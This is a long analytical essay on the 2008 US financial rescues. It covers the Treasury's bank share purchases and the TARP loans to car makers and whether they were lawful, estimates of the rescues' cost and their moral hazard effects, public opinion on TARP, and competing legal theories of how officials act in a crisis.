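On Monday, October 13, Paulson called the heads of nine large banks to the Treasury in Washington. The banks included JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America, Wells Fargo, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. Bernanke, Geithner and the FDIC's chair, Sheila Bair, joined him. Paulson offered to buy $125 billion of preferred shares in the nine banks, and all of them agreed the same day.

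These purchases began the Capital Purchase Program, which had a budget of $250 billion, equal to all the funding in the act's first stage. The shares had no ordinary voting rights. They paid a dividend of 5% a year for five years and 9% after that, an increase that encouraged banks to buy them back. The Treasury also received warrants to buy common shares worth 15% of its investment.

Officials wanted healthy banks to join so that taking the money would carry no stigma. But a sound bank had little reason to want a new shareholder, and the act let the Treasury buy shares without giving it any power to make a bank sell them. Officials planned to tell any bank that found the offer unappealing that its regulator would require it to take capital anyway, according to talking points for the meeting that the campaign group Judicial Watch obtained in 2009.

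Regulators had the power to make a weak bank raise capital, but using that power to threaten all nine banks, whatever their condition, is harder to defend. The purchases were voluntary in form because the banks signed contracts, and none of the banks challenged them in court. But the government got their agreement partly by warning them what its regulators might be able to do under a different law.

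Alvarez and colleagues say the legal basis for buying bank shares "was never in doubt". They are right as far as the act's wording goes. A share is a financial instrument, and the catch-all covered any financial instrument that met its conditions. The section on executive pay also mentions purchases that give the Secretary "a meaningful equity or debt position" in a firm. The catch-all had appeared on September 21, so members of Congress had almost two weeks to notice how broad it was.

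Despite their assurance, Congress may not have understood what it was approving. Neil Barofsky, TARP's first special inspector general, told senators that people had first imagined a fairly simple program to buy and manage "toxic" assets (Barofsky 2009, *Statement of Neil Barofsky*). On November 12, Paulson announced that the Treasury no longer planned to buy mortgage securities, which he had requested the money to do. The change was lawful and probably wise, but it gave members who had voted for the bill a good reason to feel misled.

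### The car makers

General Motors and Chrysler were in trouble long before the panic. Foreign competitors had been taking their customers for years, and American car sales in 2008 were the lowest in 26 years. The credit crisis made their problems much worse. About 90% of buyers paid for their cars with loans, and the finance companies linked to the two manufacturers could no longer raise enough money, according to the Congressional Oversight Panel's *September Oversight Report* (2009). By December neither manufacturer could borrow enough to keep operating.

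On December 10 the House passed a bill to lend car makers $14 billion from an Energy Department program for advanced vehicles. The next day, a Senate motion to move ahead with the legislation received 52 votes to 35, short of the 60 it needed. The Bush administration had held that car makers were not eligible for TARP, but on December 19 it announced that it would lend them TARP money.

GM received $13.4 billion and Chrysler $4 billion. Between December 31 and January 16, GM drew $9.4 billion and Chrysler drew its full $4 billion, which used up the last of TARP's first $350 billion. GM's remaining $4 billion had to come from the second half of the program, which Congress could have blocked by resolution but did not. GM drew that money on February 17.

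The Obama administration then financed both companies through bankruptcy, which left taxpayers with 61% of the new GM and 10% of the new Chrysler. By August 2009, the Treasury had used $85 billion of TARP money to support the industry. The panel found that the Treasury had bargained much harder with car makers than with banks. Banks received money without a review of their business plans, and their shareholders kept their stakes. The car makers received most of their money only after filing for bankruptcy, which wiped out their shareholders and cut what they owed to many creditors.

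### Was General Motors a financial institution?

The act let the Treasury buy troubled assets only from a "financial institution". It defined the term as "any institution" that was established and regulated under American law and had significant operations in the country, "including, but not limited to", banks, credit unions, securities dealers and insurance companies.

Taken literally, this definition could include General Motors, because the company was an institution under American law, the government regulated it, and the list of examples was not exhaustive. Courts normally follow Congress's definition of a term even if it differs from everyday usage.

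But that reading makes the word "financial" redundant. A grocery chain or a hospital would qualify too, and Congress could have written "any company". Courts usually read a general phrase that accompanies a list of examples as covering only things of the same kind, and every example in the act was a financial business. The act's stated purpose was to restore "liquidity and stability to the financial system".

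The Treasury could point to the car makers' links with GMAC and Chrysler Financial, which lent to dealers and customers and so were financial institutions in the ordinary sense. That is a good reason to lend to GMAC or Chrysler Financial, but the December loans went to the manufacturers. The argument would also make the definition of "financial institution" nearly unlimited, because almost every large company has some connection with a lender.

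The Treasury also had to satisfy the catch-all. GM's promise to repay a loan is a financial instrument, but the Secretary also had to find that buying it was necessary for financial market stability. The White House's public case on December 19 was mainly about jobs and growth. It estimated that the failure of the car makers would put about 1.1 million people out of work and reduce economic growth by more than one percentage point. Losses on that scale would have hurt banks in an already weak financial system, so the Secretary had a reasonable argument on this condition, but that argument did not show that a car maker was a financial institution.

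The better reading is that the act did not cover car makers. The failed December bill lends only weak support to that reading. The House and most of the senators who voted had supported going ahead, so Congress as a body had not decided against a rescue. A December vote is also poor evidence of what Congress meant in October. The government likewise could not treat Congress's failure to block the second $350 billion in January as approval of the car loans, because that vote concerned the whole program.

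The failed bill matters more for the legitimacy of the loans. The administration had agreed that it needed a new law, failed to get one and then changed its reading of the old one. The oversight panel said the Treasury's authority was the subject of "considerable debate". It asked the Treasury to publish the legal analysis behind its decision, and was still asking nine months after the first loans.

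### The Chrysler case

Creditors brought the question to court when Chrysler went bankrupt in the spring of 2009. Under the government's plan, a new company would buy Chrysler's main business for $2 billion. The money would go to lenders with a claim on Chrysler's assets, who were owed $6.9 billion and would receive about 29 cents on the dollar. Lenders holding more than 90% of the debt accepted. Three Indiana public funds, which held less than 1%, objected. They argued that the sale broke bankruptcy law, and that it was illegal in any case because the Treasury had no authority to spend TARP money on a car maker.

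The federal appeals court in New York approved the sale in June 2009 and explained its reasons in August. It rejected the bankruptcy arguments and ruled that the funds had no standing to sue over TARP because the rescue had not injured them, so it never decided whether a car maker was a financial institution. Without the government's money Chrysler would have closed, and the court accepted evidence that a liquidation would have brought the lenders no more than the sale did.

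The Supreme Court had refused to delay the sale, which closed on June 10. In December 2009 the Court erased the appeals court's judgment and ordered the lower court to dismiss the case as moot, since the sale was already complete. The case left no binding appeals court ruling on TARP or on the bankruptcy questions.

The reasoning on standing is sound, but it makes this kind of spending very hard to challenge. A company's creditors are usually better off with a rescue, so the more money an agency puts in, the harder it is for them to show an injury. Taxpayers rarely have standing either. A competitor might have had a case, but Ford had backed government help for its rivals, partly because it shared suppliers with them. The panel was right that the Treasury had faced "no effective challenge", but that is weak evidence that the loans were lawful.

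### Did Congress delegate too much?

Some critics made a more basic objection that applied to both bank shares and car loans. The Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws, and the Supreme Court lets Congress leave decisions to officials if the law contains an "intelligible principle" to guide them. The critics argued that "financial market stability" was too vague to count. The act also listed nine matters for the Secretary to consider, including taxpayers' returns, jobs, home ownership and the finances of cities, so he could justify almost any purchase.

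This objection would probably have failed in court. The Supreme Court had not struck down a federal law on this ground since the 1930s, and it had upheld instructions as general as regulating in the "public interest". TARP also had a spending limit and an expiry date, and most of its money went to the kinds of firms that Congress had named.

The car loans made the act harder to defend constitutionally. The more broadly the Treasury read "financial institution", the less the law limited who could receive the money. If the term covered any regulated company, Congress had given one official up to $700 billion to invest in whichever businesses he thought important to financial stability. Courts try to avoid readings that raise serious constitutional doubts, which is another reason to think the act covered banks and insurers but not car makers.

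## What the rescues cost and whether they encouraged risk-taking

*The financial crisis bailouts* (Lucas 2019) collects claims about what the rescues cost and argues that both the low and the high ones mislead. President Obama claimed in 2012 that the government "got back every dime used to rescue the banks", which leaves out the chance that the banks might not have paid. A 2015 guest article in Forbes put the government's total commitment at $16.8 trillion, but that figure counts all the money the government put at risk, most of which was never likely to be lost.

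### Three measures of one loan

Lucas, a finance professor at MIT, separates three measures of what a rescue costs:

- Cash returned is what the government received minus what it paid out. Nobody knows this figure until years later.
- Fair value compares the money the government paid with what private investors would have paid at the time for the same claim. The difference is the subsidy.
- Expected future cost is an estimate from before a crisis, when a rescue may never happen.

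Suppose the Treasury lends a struggling firm $100 million for a year at 5%. The firm has a 90% chance of repaying the full $105 million and a 10% chance of failing and repaying only a third of that, or $35 million. On average, the Treasury will get back $98 million.

Private lenders would want enough interest to cover that average loss, plus extra for the risk, because the firm is most likely to fail in a slump, when their other loans are also going bad. If they would charge 15%, the firm's promise to pay $105 million in a year is worth $91.3 million ($105 million ÷ 1.15). The Treasury paid $100 million for it, so the subsidy is $8.7 million.

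A year later the firm repays the loan in full, and officials can truthfully say that the Treasury made a $5 million profit. But the loan was still a subsidy, because the firm paid $10 million less in interest than a private lender would have charged, and taxpayers received far too little for taking a one-in-ten risk of losing $65 million.

In a calm year before the crisis, people might have seen only a 5% chance that the firm would ever need such a loan. The expected cost would then have been 5% of $8.7 million, or about $0.4 million.

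For Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the three measures are hundreds of billions of dollars apart:

| Measure | Result for the government |
|---|---|
| Expected cost over ten years, estimated as of 2006 | Cost of about $8 billion |
| Fair value around the time of the rescue | Cost of $311 billion |
| Cash returned by 2014 | Profit of $58 billion |

The cash figure compares the $187 billion the Treasury had paid the two companies with the $245 billion it had collected from them. It leaves out the years taxpayers waited for the money, the risk they took and the Treasury's continuing promise to support both companies. The 2006 estimate judged the companies' risk by their share prices, which were steady at the time. Its accuracy therefore depended on investors' foresight, which was poor.

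### The official cost of TARP

The Treasury recovered the last of its TARP investments in September 2023. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates costs for Congress, put the net cost at $31 billion in its final report on the program. The table uses figures from CBO (2024) and leaves out one very small program.

| Use of the money | Paid out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bank shares under the Capital Purchase Program | $205 billion | Gain of $16 billion |
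| Extra aid to Citigroup and Bank of America | $40 billion | Gain of $8 billion |
| AIG | $68 billion | Cost of $15 billion |
| Car industry | $80 billion | Cost of $12 billion |
| Partnerships to support securities markets | $19 billion | Gain of $3 billion |
| Help for homeowners and mortgage programs | $31 billion | Cost of $31 billion |

The government made money on the banks, which attracted most of the public anger. The largest cost came from the mortgage programs, which mostly gave out money that did not have to be repaid. The AIG line leaves out $17.55 billion that the Treasury received from AIG shares it held outside TARP, according to OMB's *Analytical Perspectives*, a White House budget document.

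CBO's final figure reflects what actually happened, adjusted for the timing of payments. Its earlier forecasts were much higher. At one point CBO expected a cost as high as $356 billion, according to the trade publication HousingWire. In March 2010, CBO's *The Troubled Asset Relief Program* put the cost at $109 billion. CBO lowered it to $66 billion in August, partly because banks had bought back more of their shares, and to $25 billion by November. The Los Angeles Times' *TARP program to cost U.S. taxpayers $25 billion, CBO says* (2010) quotes CBO as saying that such a low cost "was not apparent" when TARP began. CBO's last report places the result near the low end of the range that people had thought possible at the start, but taxpayers were exposed to that whole range in October 2008.

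### What the bank shares were worth

Paulson told the public in October 2008 that buying bank shares was "an investment, not an expenditure". In December the Treasury said the shares were valued "at or near par", meaning about $100 for every $100 it had spent.

The Congressional Oversight Panel checked this claim by hiring Duff and Phelps to estimate what investors would have paid for the Treasury's shares and warrants just after it announced each purchase. Those prices already reflected investors' hopes for the rescue. The panel's *Valuing Treasury's Acquisitions* (2009) extrapolates from the ten largest purchases to estimate that the Treasury paid $254 billion in total for securities worth about $176 billion, a shortfall of $78 billion.

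In the program for healthy banks, the Treasury received securities worth about $78 for every $100 it invested. It offered every bank the same terms, so the weakest banks got the largest subsidies. The subsidy was 7% of the money Wells Fargo received, compared with 42% for Morgan Stanley. JPMorgan received $25 billion in return for securities worth $20.6 billion, a subsidy of $4.4 billion. Like the firm in the example, it received a subsidy even though it paid the money back.

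Nearly half the subsidy in the healthy-bank program came from one contract term, which let banks buy back their shares from the Treasury at face value. If a bank recovered and its shares became worth $110, it could buy them back for $100. If it got into more trouble, the Treasury was left holding shares worth less than it had paid.

The panel also valued three private investments from the same weeks. For every $100 invested, Berkshire Hathaway received securities worth $110 from Goldman Sachs, investors from Qatar and Abu Dhabi received $123 from Barclays, and Mitsubishi received $91 from Morgan Stanley. The panel concluded that private investors had received at least as much as they paid, but that was true of only two of the three deals. Its advisers warned against comparing these deals directly with the Treasury's, but even Mitsubishi's 9% shortfall was smaller than the 22% average for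 the Treasury's healthy-bank purchases. CBO separately found a shortfall of $64 billion in TARP's transactions through the end of 2008.

The obvious objection is that market prices in October 2008 were an unreliable guide to value. The Fed had justified Maiden Lane by arguing that a government can wait for prices to recover, and the same argument applies to bank shares. Lucas replies that waiting doesn't remove the risk. The government can borrow at low rates only because taxpayers back its debts, so taxpayers bear the risk as shareholders would and should value it the same way.

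Her reply is convincing about the risk that a bank would fail, but less so about the difficulty of selling the shares. The estimated cost of selling such large holdings made up about a fifth of the subsidy that Duff and Phelps found, and a government willing to wait can avoid much of that cost. Without it, the $78 billion shortfall would be roughly $62 billion, which is still far too large for the purchases to count as "at or near par".

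The panel criticized the Treasury for describing a subsidy as a fair exchange and never explaining why some banks should receive more than others. It did not say that the subsidy was a mistake. Charging weak banks more might have revealed to the market which ones were weak.

### Adding up all the rescues

Lucas puts the fair-value cost of all the rescues at $498 billion:

| Rescue | Fair-value cost |
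|---|---|
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | $311 billion |
| TARP | $90 billion |
| Federal Housing Administration | $60 billion |
| Federal Reserve emergency programs | $21 billion |
| FDIC guarantees | $10 billion |
| Small Business Lending Fund | $6 billion |

Lucas counts a cost of $21 billion for the Fed's lending, although the Congressional Research Service reports that borrowers repaid every section 13(3) loan and the Fed earned more than $30 billion. The cost reflects CBO's estimate that the Fed had charged some borrowers less than the risk justified. This subsidy was small relative to the amount at risk, since section 13(3) lending reached $710 billion in November 2008. Collateral and short terms kept it down, and TARP had agreed to take the first losses on some of the riskiest loans.

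Some of Lucas's estimates are much firmer than others. For the FDIC, she assumes a 10% chance that the agency would have drawn its entire $500 billion credit line at the Treasury and failed to repay a fifth of it, which gives a cost of $10 billion. She calls these assumptions "admittedly arbitrary". For TARP, she starts with CBO's $64 billion and adds a subsidy at a similar rate on another $100 billion that she assumes people expected the Treasury to spend. She had advised the oversight panel on its valuation, so her TARP figure is not an independent check on the panel's.

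The largest item comes from CBO's models of mortgage defaults. CBO made the estimate about a year after the government took over Fannie and Freddie, when it was clearer how the government would use its powers, so the figure is not quite the value on the day the government took the risk.

The total also depends on what counts as a rescue. *How Much Do Guarantees and Bailouts Cost the Government?* (Lucas 2024) gives a narrower total of $418 billion, which leaves out the Federal Housing Administration, a government agency that insures mortgages, and the $20 billion of aid to Fannie and Freddie for mortgages they guaranteed in 2010. The agency's cost arose because it charged too little for its insurance.

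These totals leave out the benefit of avoiding a deeper slump and any harm from making the next crisis more likely. Lucas thinks $500 billion is large enough to justify asking whether the government could have protected taxpayers better. She also thinks it is small enough that rules to prevent every future rescue might cost more than they save.

### Who gained from the rescues

Defenders say the rescues gave owners and managers little reason to gamble. Shareholders of Fannie and Freddie lost nearly everything, and so did executives whose wealth was in their own company's shares. The largest direct gains went to unsecured creditors, above all those who had lent to Fannie and Freddie, including foreign governments. China alone held $454 billion of long-term debt from federal agencies and companies such as Fannie and Freddie in June 2009, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Lucas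 cites. If the government protected creditors, the moral hazard should lie mainly with them.

This is right about who gained in 2008, but owners had already gained in earlier years, when the expectation of a rescue made borrowing cheaper. If a firm owes $100 billion and pays 0.2 percentage points less interest as a result, it saves $200 million a year. Its owners can take the savings as dividends, which they keep if the firm later fails.

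Bank shareholders also did better than shareholders of Fannie and Freddie, because TARP let the banks' shareholders keep their stakes. Lucas cites a study by Pietro Veronesi and Luigi Zingales, who estimated that the aid to large banks raised the combined value of the banks' shares and debt by $131 billion, at a cost to taxpayers of $25 billion to $47 billion. They suggest the gain exceeded the cost because the aid made expensive bankruptcies less likely.

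### Whether TARP banks took more risk

In *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios* (2012), Ran Duchin and Denis Sosyura tested for moral hazard in the banks' own behavior. They collected records of which banks had applied to the Capital Purchase Program and which the government had approved or turned down, then compared how each group's risk changed after the decisions. This comparison removes the effect of anything that hit both groups equally, such as the recession. They also had data on nearly every mortgage application in the country from 2006 to 2010, so they could check whether a bank had become less cautious or had received riskier applications.

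Approved banks did not lend noticeably more than similar banks that the government had turned down, but they took more risk:

| Measure | Change at approved banks, relative to banks turned down |
|---|---|
| Share of applications approved for mortgages that were large relative to income | Up 4.9 percentage points |
| Average interest yield on loans | Up 23.1% |
| Holdings of risky securities | Up 6.8% |
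| Holdings of safer securities | Down 11.2% |
| Capital as a share of assets | Up 13.6% |
| Estimated risk of default | Up 21.4% |

The last two lines seem to contradict each other because more capital should make a bank safer. But approved banks moved into riskier assets, which more than offset the added capital. They did this mostly within categories that the capital rules treated alike, for example by replacing a safe mortgage with a riskier one, so they looked safer by the regulators' ratios.

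The main difficulty with this evidence is that approval was not random, and the government may have favored banks whose risk was about to rise anyway. Duchin and Sosyura addressed this by matching banks by financial condition. They also used the fact that banks were more likely to be approved, for reasons unrelated to their health, if their district's representative sat on one of the House finance committees. Their results held under both methods. But the second method works only if these connections did not affect lending in other ways, and a representative who helped a local bank get federal money might also have urged it to lend to more local borrowers.

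Banks that won approval but never received the money provide a better clue. Their risk rose about as much as that of the banks that did receive it, so neither new capital nor the government's conditions on the money can explain their increase. Duchin and Sosyura suggest that a bank and its lenders took approval as a sign that the government would probably protect the bank again. Approved banks also later wrote off more bad loans, so Duchin and Sosyura reject the idea that these banks had merely found bargains in a depressed market.

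The comparison can't show how much of the gap came from approved banks taking more risk. The share of risky mortgages rose at those banks, but it also fell at the banks the government turned down. The rejected banks may have concluded that nobody would save them, which would fit the moral hazard explanation. They may also have been under more pressure from their regulators.

*Risky business*, from the Spanish business school Esade, notes that Duchin and Sosyura left out the largest banks, so their study offers little evidence about them. Esade also describes a later study by Del Viva and colleagues, which covers 1980 to 2014 and finds that rescues made bank shares more like lottery tickets, with a small chance of a very large gain. The longer period makes it less likely that the result is peculiar to 2008.

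### What lenders charge large banks

Most of the evidence on the largest banks comes from the interest they pay. Economists usually look at the spread, the extra interest a borrower pays compared with the Treasury. Lenders who expect to bear losses should charge a riskier bank a higher spread, but the spread should rise less with risk if they expect a rescue.

Forssbæck and Nielsen studied debt that is repaid after other debts if a bank fails, using a sample of 123 bank holding companies from 2004 to 2013. Lenders charged riskier banks more, but this link weakened when a TARP rescue was more likely. The weakening disappeared when the researchers excluded the largest banks, so lenders seem to have expected protection mainly for those banks.

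*Large Bank Holding Companies* (2014), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, compared bond spreads at bank holding companies of different sizes. According to American Banker, a GAO official told senators that large companies had lower funding costs during the crisis but that the evidence for recent years was "mixed". Many of the investors and other market participants GAO interviewed thought the reforms after the crisis had made a rescue less likely but had not ruled it out.

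But size alone can lower borrowing costs, because a large bank's bonds are easier to sell and its business is usually spread across more places. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of CBO, told the same hearing that measuring the subsidy is "an elusive quest" because so many other factors affect these costs (American Action Forum's *Examining the GAO Report on Expectations of Government Support* (2014)).

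Acharya and Anginer partly avoid this problem by comparing how strongly spreads respond to risk. Before the 2010 reforms, spreads responded less to risk at large financial firms than at small financial firms or at large companies outside finance. If size alone explained the weaker response, the large companies outside finance would have shown it too. After 2012, the difference between large and small financial firms was gone.

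Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025), in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, went further and estimated the probability of a rescue. Leaving aside the premium for bearing risk, the spread on a bank's debt is roughly

chance of insolvency × chance of no rescue × share of the debt lost without a rescue.

Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of becoming insolvent each year, and its lenders would lose half their money without a rescue. If lenders put the chance of no rescue at 5%, the spread is 0.05%. If they raise that estimate to 13%, the spread becomes 0.13%, although the bank is no more likely to become insolvent. An economist who knows the spread and can estimate the chance of insolvency and the size of the loss can therefore work out how likely lenders think a rescue is.

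Berndt and her colleagues applied a more detailed model to the accounts, debt prices and share prices of six of the largest American banks from 2001 to 2023. Before the crisis, prices implied only about a 5% chance that the government would let such a bank's creditors take losses. The implied chance then rose to about 10% and eventually to as much as 20%, according to the American Economic Association's *Still too big to fail?* (2025). For the same risk of insolvency, the banks paid professional lenders roughly 170% more for debt than they had before the crisis.

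These estimates depend on the model's measure of insolvency risk. If the banks were riskier after the crisis than the model assumes, lenders charged more for that reason, and expectations of a rescue fell by less than the study finds. But the study's findings are consistent with those of Acharya and Anginer, who used a different method.

Volcker had expected the Bear Stearns rescue to make lenders count on more help, but lenders to the largest banks seem to have counted on it for years already, so their confidence had little room to grow. Their confidence fell after 2008, when the government let Lehman's creditors take heavy losses, and stayed lower through the reforms that followed. The prices don't show how much of the decline came from Lehman's failure rather than the new laws.

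In the model, the chance of a rescue still averages about 87%. The lower expectations also depend on a promise to make creditors bear losses. In an earlier note, EDHEC's *Still Too Big to Fail?*, Duffie wrote that it remained to be seen whether governments would have the resolve to impose those losses the next time a large bank came close to failing.

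## Public consent and the rule of law after the rescues

TARP became less popular as its expected cost fell. On the weekend after Congress passed it, a narrow plurality of voters, 42%, called it the right thing to do, according to Pew Research Center's *Economic Bailout* (2008). By early 2010, although banks were buying back their shares, 60% of Americans disapproved of aid to banks and only 32% approved. Wallach (2015), in *Democratically accountable adhocracy?*, reports these figures and adds that more people thought TARP and the car rescues had hurt the economy than helped it. Opinion had clearly turned, but the two polls do not measure the change exactly, because the first was about voters' views of the whole package and the second was about Americans' views of aid to banks.

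### What people believed about TARP

Pew Research Center's *Was TARP Passed Under Bush or Obama?* (2010) found that 34% of Americans knew the program had become law under President Bush, while 47% thought it had passed under President Obama. Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to get this wrong, so party loyalty does not explain the mistake. People more likely made it because Obama continued the program and chose Geithner, one of the main officials behind the 2008 rescues, to run the Treasury.

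Even fewer people knew about the repayments. After the November 2010 elections, Pew found that 16% knew banks had repaid more than half of the money, according to RTTNews' *Poll Shows Less Than Half Of Americans Know GOP Won House*. Another 36% thought banks had repaid less than half, and 16% thought banks had repaid nothing.

*The Political Economy of TARP* (Hoffman, 2012) uses Pew's surveys to document these misunderstandings and calls TARP one of the most "hated, misunderstood, and effective policies" in modern economic history. Better information might have softened some of the hostility, but someone who knew the facts could still have objected that the Treasury received securities worth about $78 for every $100 it paid healthy banks.

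People may also have mixed up TARP with the stimulus, the package of spending and tax cuts that Congress passed in February 2009. A Democratic pollster told the Washington Post in 2010 that voters who disliked the stimulus felt their money had gone to bail out big banks and corporations while they lost their jobs. CEPR's *Voters Confuse the Bailout With the Stimulus and Post Won't Tell Readers* (2010) takes this as evidence of confusion. But the pollster's remark could equally describe voters who knew the difference and thought both programs had helped the wrong people.

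### Anger at the rescues, the recession and the lack of mortgage relief

Unemployment stayed just below 10% in 2010, so many people had reason to be angry whatever the government did for banks. Polls about blame help a little to separate anger about the economy from anger about the bank rescue. Center for American Progress' *Public Opinion Snapshot* cites a survey in which 60% of the public gave the Bush administration a great deal or a good amount of blame for the economy, compared with 42% for Obama's. Yet people named Obama more often than Bush as the president behind the bank rescue, which is hard to explain if the rescue was unpopular only because people blamed one president for everything.

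The resentment also outlasted the recession. Scanlon (2015), in *Poll*, describes a Pew survey from more than five years after the recession ended. In it, 72% of respondents said government policies since the recession had done little or nothing for the middle class, and most thought the benefits had gone to the wealthy, large corporations and financial institutions. The question covered economic policy in general, not just the rescues, but the answers suggest that people still cared about who had gained.

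Many voters had expected TARP to prevent foreclosures. The Treasury promised that its main program to lower mortgage payments would permanently modify three million loans, but after a year it had modified about 230,000. Wallach attributes the shortfall partly to the legal difficulty of changing the terms of mortgages that lenders had packaged into securities. He also says that Paulson and Geithner saw help for homeowners as a distraction from stopping the panic.

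More generous relief for homeowners would have angered other voters. The Tea Party, a conservative protest movement that began in 2009, grew partly out of opposition to rescuing homeowners who had borrowed irresponsibly. Occupy Wall Street, a left-wing movement, later protested against the power of banks. So the people who were angry did not all want the same alternative policy.

The electoral harm to members of Congress from voting for TARP is hard to measure. Most Democrats who supported it also voted for the stimulus, and high unemployment hurt their party in 2010 anyway. Republicans who voted for TARP make a better test because nearly all of them opposed the stimulus. One of them, Senator Robert Bennett of Utah, lost his party's nomination in May 2010 after opponents attacked his TARP vote. But they also attacked his work with a Democrat on health care, and one contest in a very conservative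 state can't show what happened to members in general.

Wallach thinks the greatest danger was that the government could not have responded to a second panic. Greece came close to default in the spring of 2010. If its troubles had brought down European banks, American officials would have needed new rescues, and he argues that Congress might well have refused to approve them. Europe avoided a collapse, so nobody can test this claim.

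A smaller case gives this some support. In 2009 the Treasury invited private investors to join it in buying doubtful assets from banks. The press and TARP's inspector general attacked the terms as a bad deal for taxpayers, and Congress quickly added new requirements. Wallach says investors learned that the Treasury was an unreliable partner, because Congress and the public distrusted it enough to force changes at any time.

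### When legality and legitimacy diverge

The use of a power is legal if it conforms to the statute, and legitimate if the public accepts that it was right. Public anger during the crisis peaked in March 2009, when AIG, by then almost 80% owned by the government, paid retention bonuses, many of them to employees of the unit that had brought the company down. The payments were legal because the limits on pay at TARP firms exempted contracts that firms had already signed.

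The House passed a 90% tax aimed at the bonuses, with 328 votes in favor. The Senate let it drop, partly because it was probably an unconstitutional bill of attainder, a law that punishes particular people without a trial. Many of the people who received the most returned the money because they feared public anger. Wallach argues that the government lost legitimacy in this case by obeying the law.

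Public reaction to the Treasury's guarantee of money market funds was almost the reverse. In Law & Liberty's *The Adhoc-racy and the Rule of Law in the 2008 Financial Crisis*, Wallach calls this use of the Exchange Stabilization Fund "probably the most legally ridiculous action of 2008". Yet the guarantee helped stop the run, and few people complained about it then or later. He concludes that legality is neither necessary nor sufficient for legitimacy. People may accept a legally doubtful action because they think it was necessary, because they trust their leaders, or because they expect officials to answer for it in some other way.

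The lack of complaints is weaker evidence of consent than Wallach suggests, because most people had never heard of the ESF and could not consent to something they did not know about. The guarantee also never paid a claim, and millions of investors benefited. But the case shows that a weak legal basis is not enough by itself to make people angry.

The public also did not object much when officials treated shareholders of AIG, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac harshly. The shareholders sued over their legal rights, but most people thought the owners of a failed company deserved their losses.

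### Does the law restrain officials in a panic?

Posner and Vermeule, in *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*, argue that law hardly restrains the executive in a crisis. They draw on Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist of the 1920s and 1930s. Legislatures write general rules based on past experience, and a crisis creates problems those rules don't cover. Only the executive branch has the staff and information to respond at once. Legislatures and courts "come too late", and by then they have little choice but to give the executive more power. Posner and Vermeule argue that politics restrains officials instead, mainly through how far the public and Congress trust them.

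Posner and Vermeule support this by comparing Bush's behavior in two crises. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, his administration defied several statutes, including those on torture and surveillance, and claimed the constitutional power to do so. In 2008 Bush asked Congress for permission. Posner and Vermeule attribute the change to his lost popularity and to the fact that a financial rescue creates more obvious winners and losers, not to differences in the law. Wallach puts Bush's approval rating at 26% in October 2008.

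But the law explains more of the difference than Posner and Vermeule acknowledge. A president can claim independent power over war as commander in chief, whereas the Treasury can spend only what Congress has appropriated. They say the crisis required more money than the Fed could supply. Paulson would have needed a new law for $700 billion even under a popular president.

Posner later took a different view of how much the law mattered. In his essay on the Fed's legal authority, he argues that the law blocked officials and that they evaded it. He also calls for wider powers, which makes sense only if lacking those powers made a difference. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim that law cannot restrain the executive in an emergency.

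In a 2009 article, Steven Davidoff and David Zaring described the response as "regulation by deal", in which the government influenced firms by negotiating with them one at a time and taking stakes in them. They thought the government had sometimes stretched the law but never truly broken it. Posner and Vermeule reply that Schmitt's theory predicts exactly this kind of improvised dealmaking under vague statutes.

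Zaring disagrees in *Review of TO THE EDGE*, his New Rambler review of Wallach's book on the crisis. He writes that late-night deals, creative readings of old statutes and repeated requests to Congress do not look like the work of an all-powerful presidency. Both sides have a point. General rules gave officials little guidance on which firms to save, as Posner and Vermeule say, but officials had to bargain because they had no legal power to order JPMorgan to buy Bear Stearns or to make Barclays guarantee Lehman's trades.

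Wallach takes a position between these views. He thinks the law mattered enough that officials looked for a plausible legal basis for each action, but that they "often sought legitimacy as an afterthought". He calls their method "adhocracy", meaning improvised decisions with weak support in the statutes and no consistent principle. He finds this understandable in the Bear Stearns rescue of March 2008 but harder to excuse six months later, and harder still under Obama.

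Critics such as Ball and the legal scholar Peter Conti-Brown believe that officials decided first and found legal reasons later. The car loans support this view, because the Bush administration did not read TARP as covering the car makers until after the December bill failed. Posner and Vermeule defend the loans by arguing that the car makers' lending operations were larger than many banks, and that Congress may have rejected the bill because TARP already covered the companies.

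### What the theories predict about Lehman and AIG

The Fed refused to lend to Lehman's parent company on September 14, 2008, and agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion two days later. AIG pledged all its assets, paid interest of about 11.5% and gave up 79.9% of its shares. The two decisions are a useful test because the same officials made them under the same statute in the same week.

| View | Lehman | AIG |
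|---|---|---|
| Politics restrains officials, but law does not (Posner and Vermeule) | Officials refuse if a rescue would cost them too much politically | Officials rescue it if they fear the consequences of failure more, even if the law is doubtful |
| Law blocks officials, who evade it (Posner's later essay) | Officials look for a way around the collateral rule | Officials present a purchase as a loan |
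| Officials stay within plausible law (Wallach) | Officials refuse because they believe the collateral is too weak | Officials lend because they believe the collateral is good |
| Officials make deals (Davidoff and Zaring) | The outcome depends on finding a buyer | The Fed demands whatever terms it can get |
| Officials find legal reasons later (critics) | The legal explanation follows the refusal | Officials choose the terms they want, then find legal support |

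The critics' prediction fits Lehman best. Bernanke first gave the legal explanation three weeks after the refusal, and Ball found no sign that anyone had calculated whether the collateral was sufficient. Posner and Vermeule's view also fits, since Paulson feared the political damage from another bailout.

Wallach's view fits the evidence less well. In the exchange with Conti-Brown that Equitable Growth reproduces, he relies on the Fed's judgment that Lehman was deeply insolvent, but that judgment did not establish whether Lehman's collateral was sufficient. Posner's later essay fits worst, because officials widened the range of collateral they accepted from other borrowers that same Sunday but did not look for a similar way to help Lehman's parent company.

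The AIG rescue fits Posner and Vermeule's theory less well than it first appears. Bailouts were no more popular on Tuesday than they had been on Sunday, though by then officials had seen the damage from Lehman's bankruptcy. The theory can explain the rescue, because officials had reason to fear the political backlash from a deeper panic. But it could also have explained a second refusal, because bailouts were unpopular. It predicts that officials will have wide discretion, but is much less specific about how they will use it.

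Wallach's view fits the AIG loan itself, which had substantial collateral, but Posner's later essay better fits the 79.9% stake. Posner and Vermeule had already called the AIG rescue the most legally questionable action before TARP, because it was formally a loan but in substance a purchase. They thought a court might accept the Fed's reading, since judges then deferred to an agency's reasonable interpretation of its own statute, a rule the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024. When AIG shareholders sued over the stake, a trial judge found that the Fed had no authority to take it, but an appeals court later threw out the claim.

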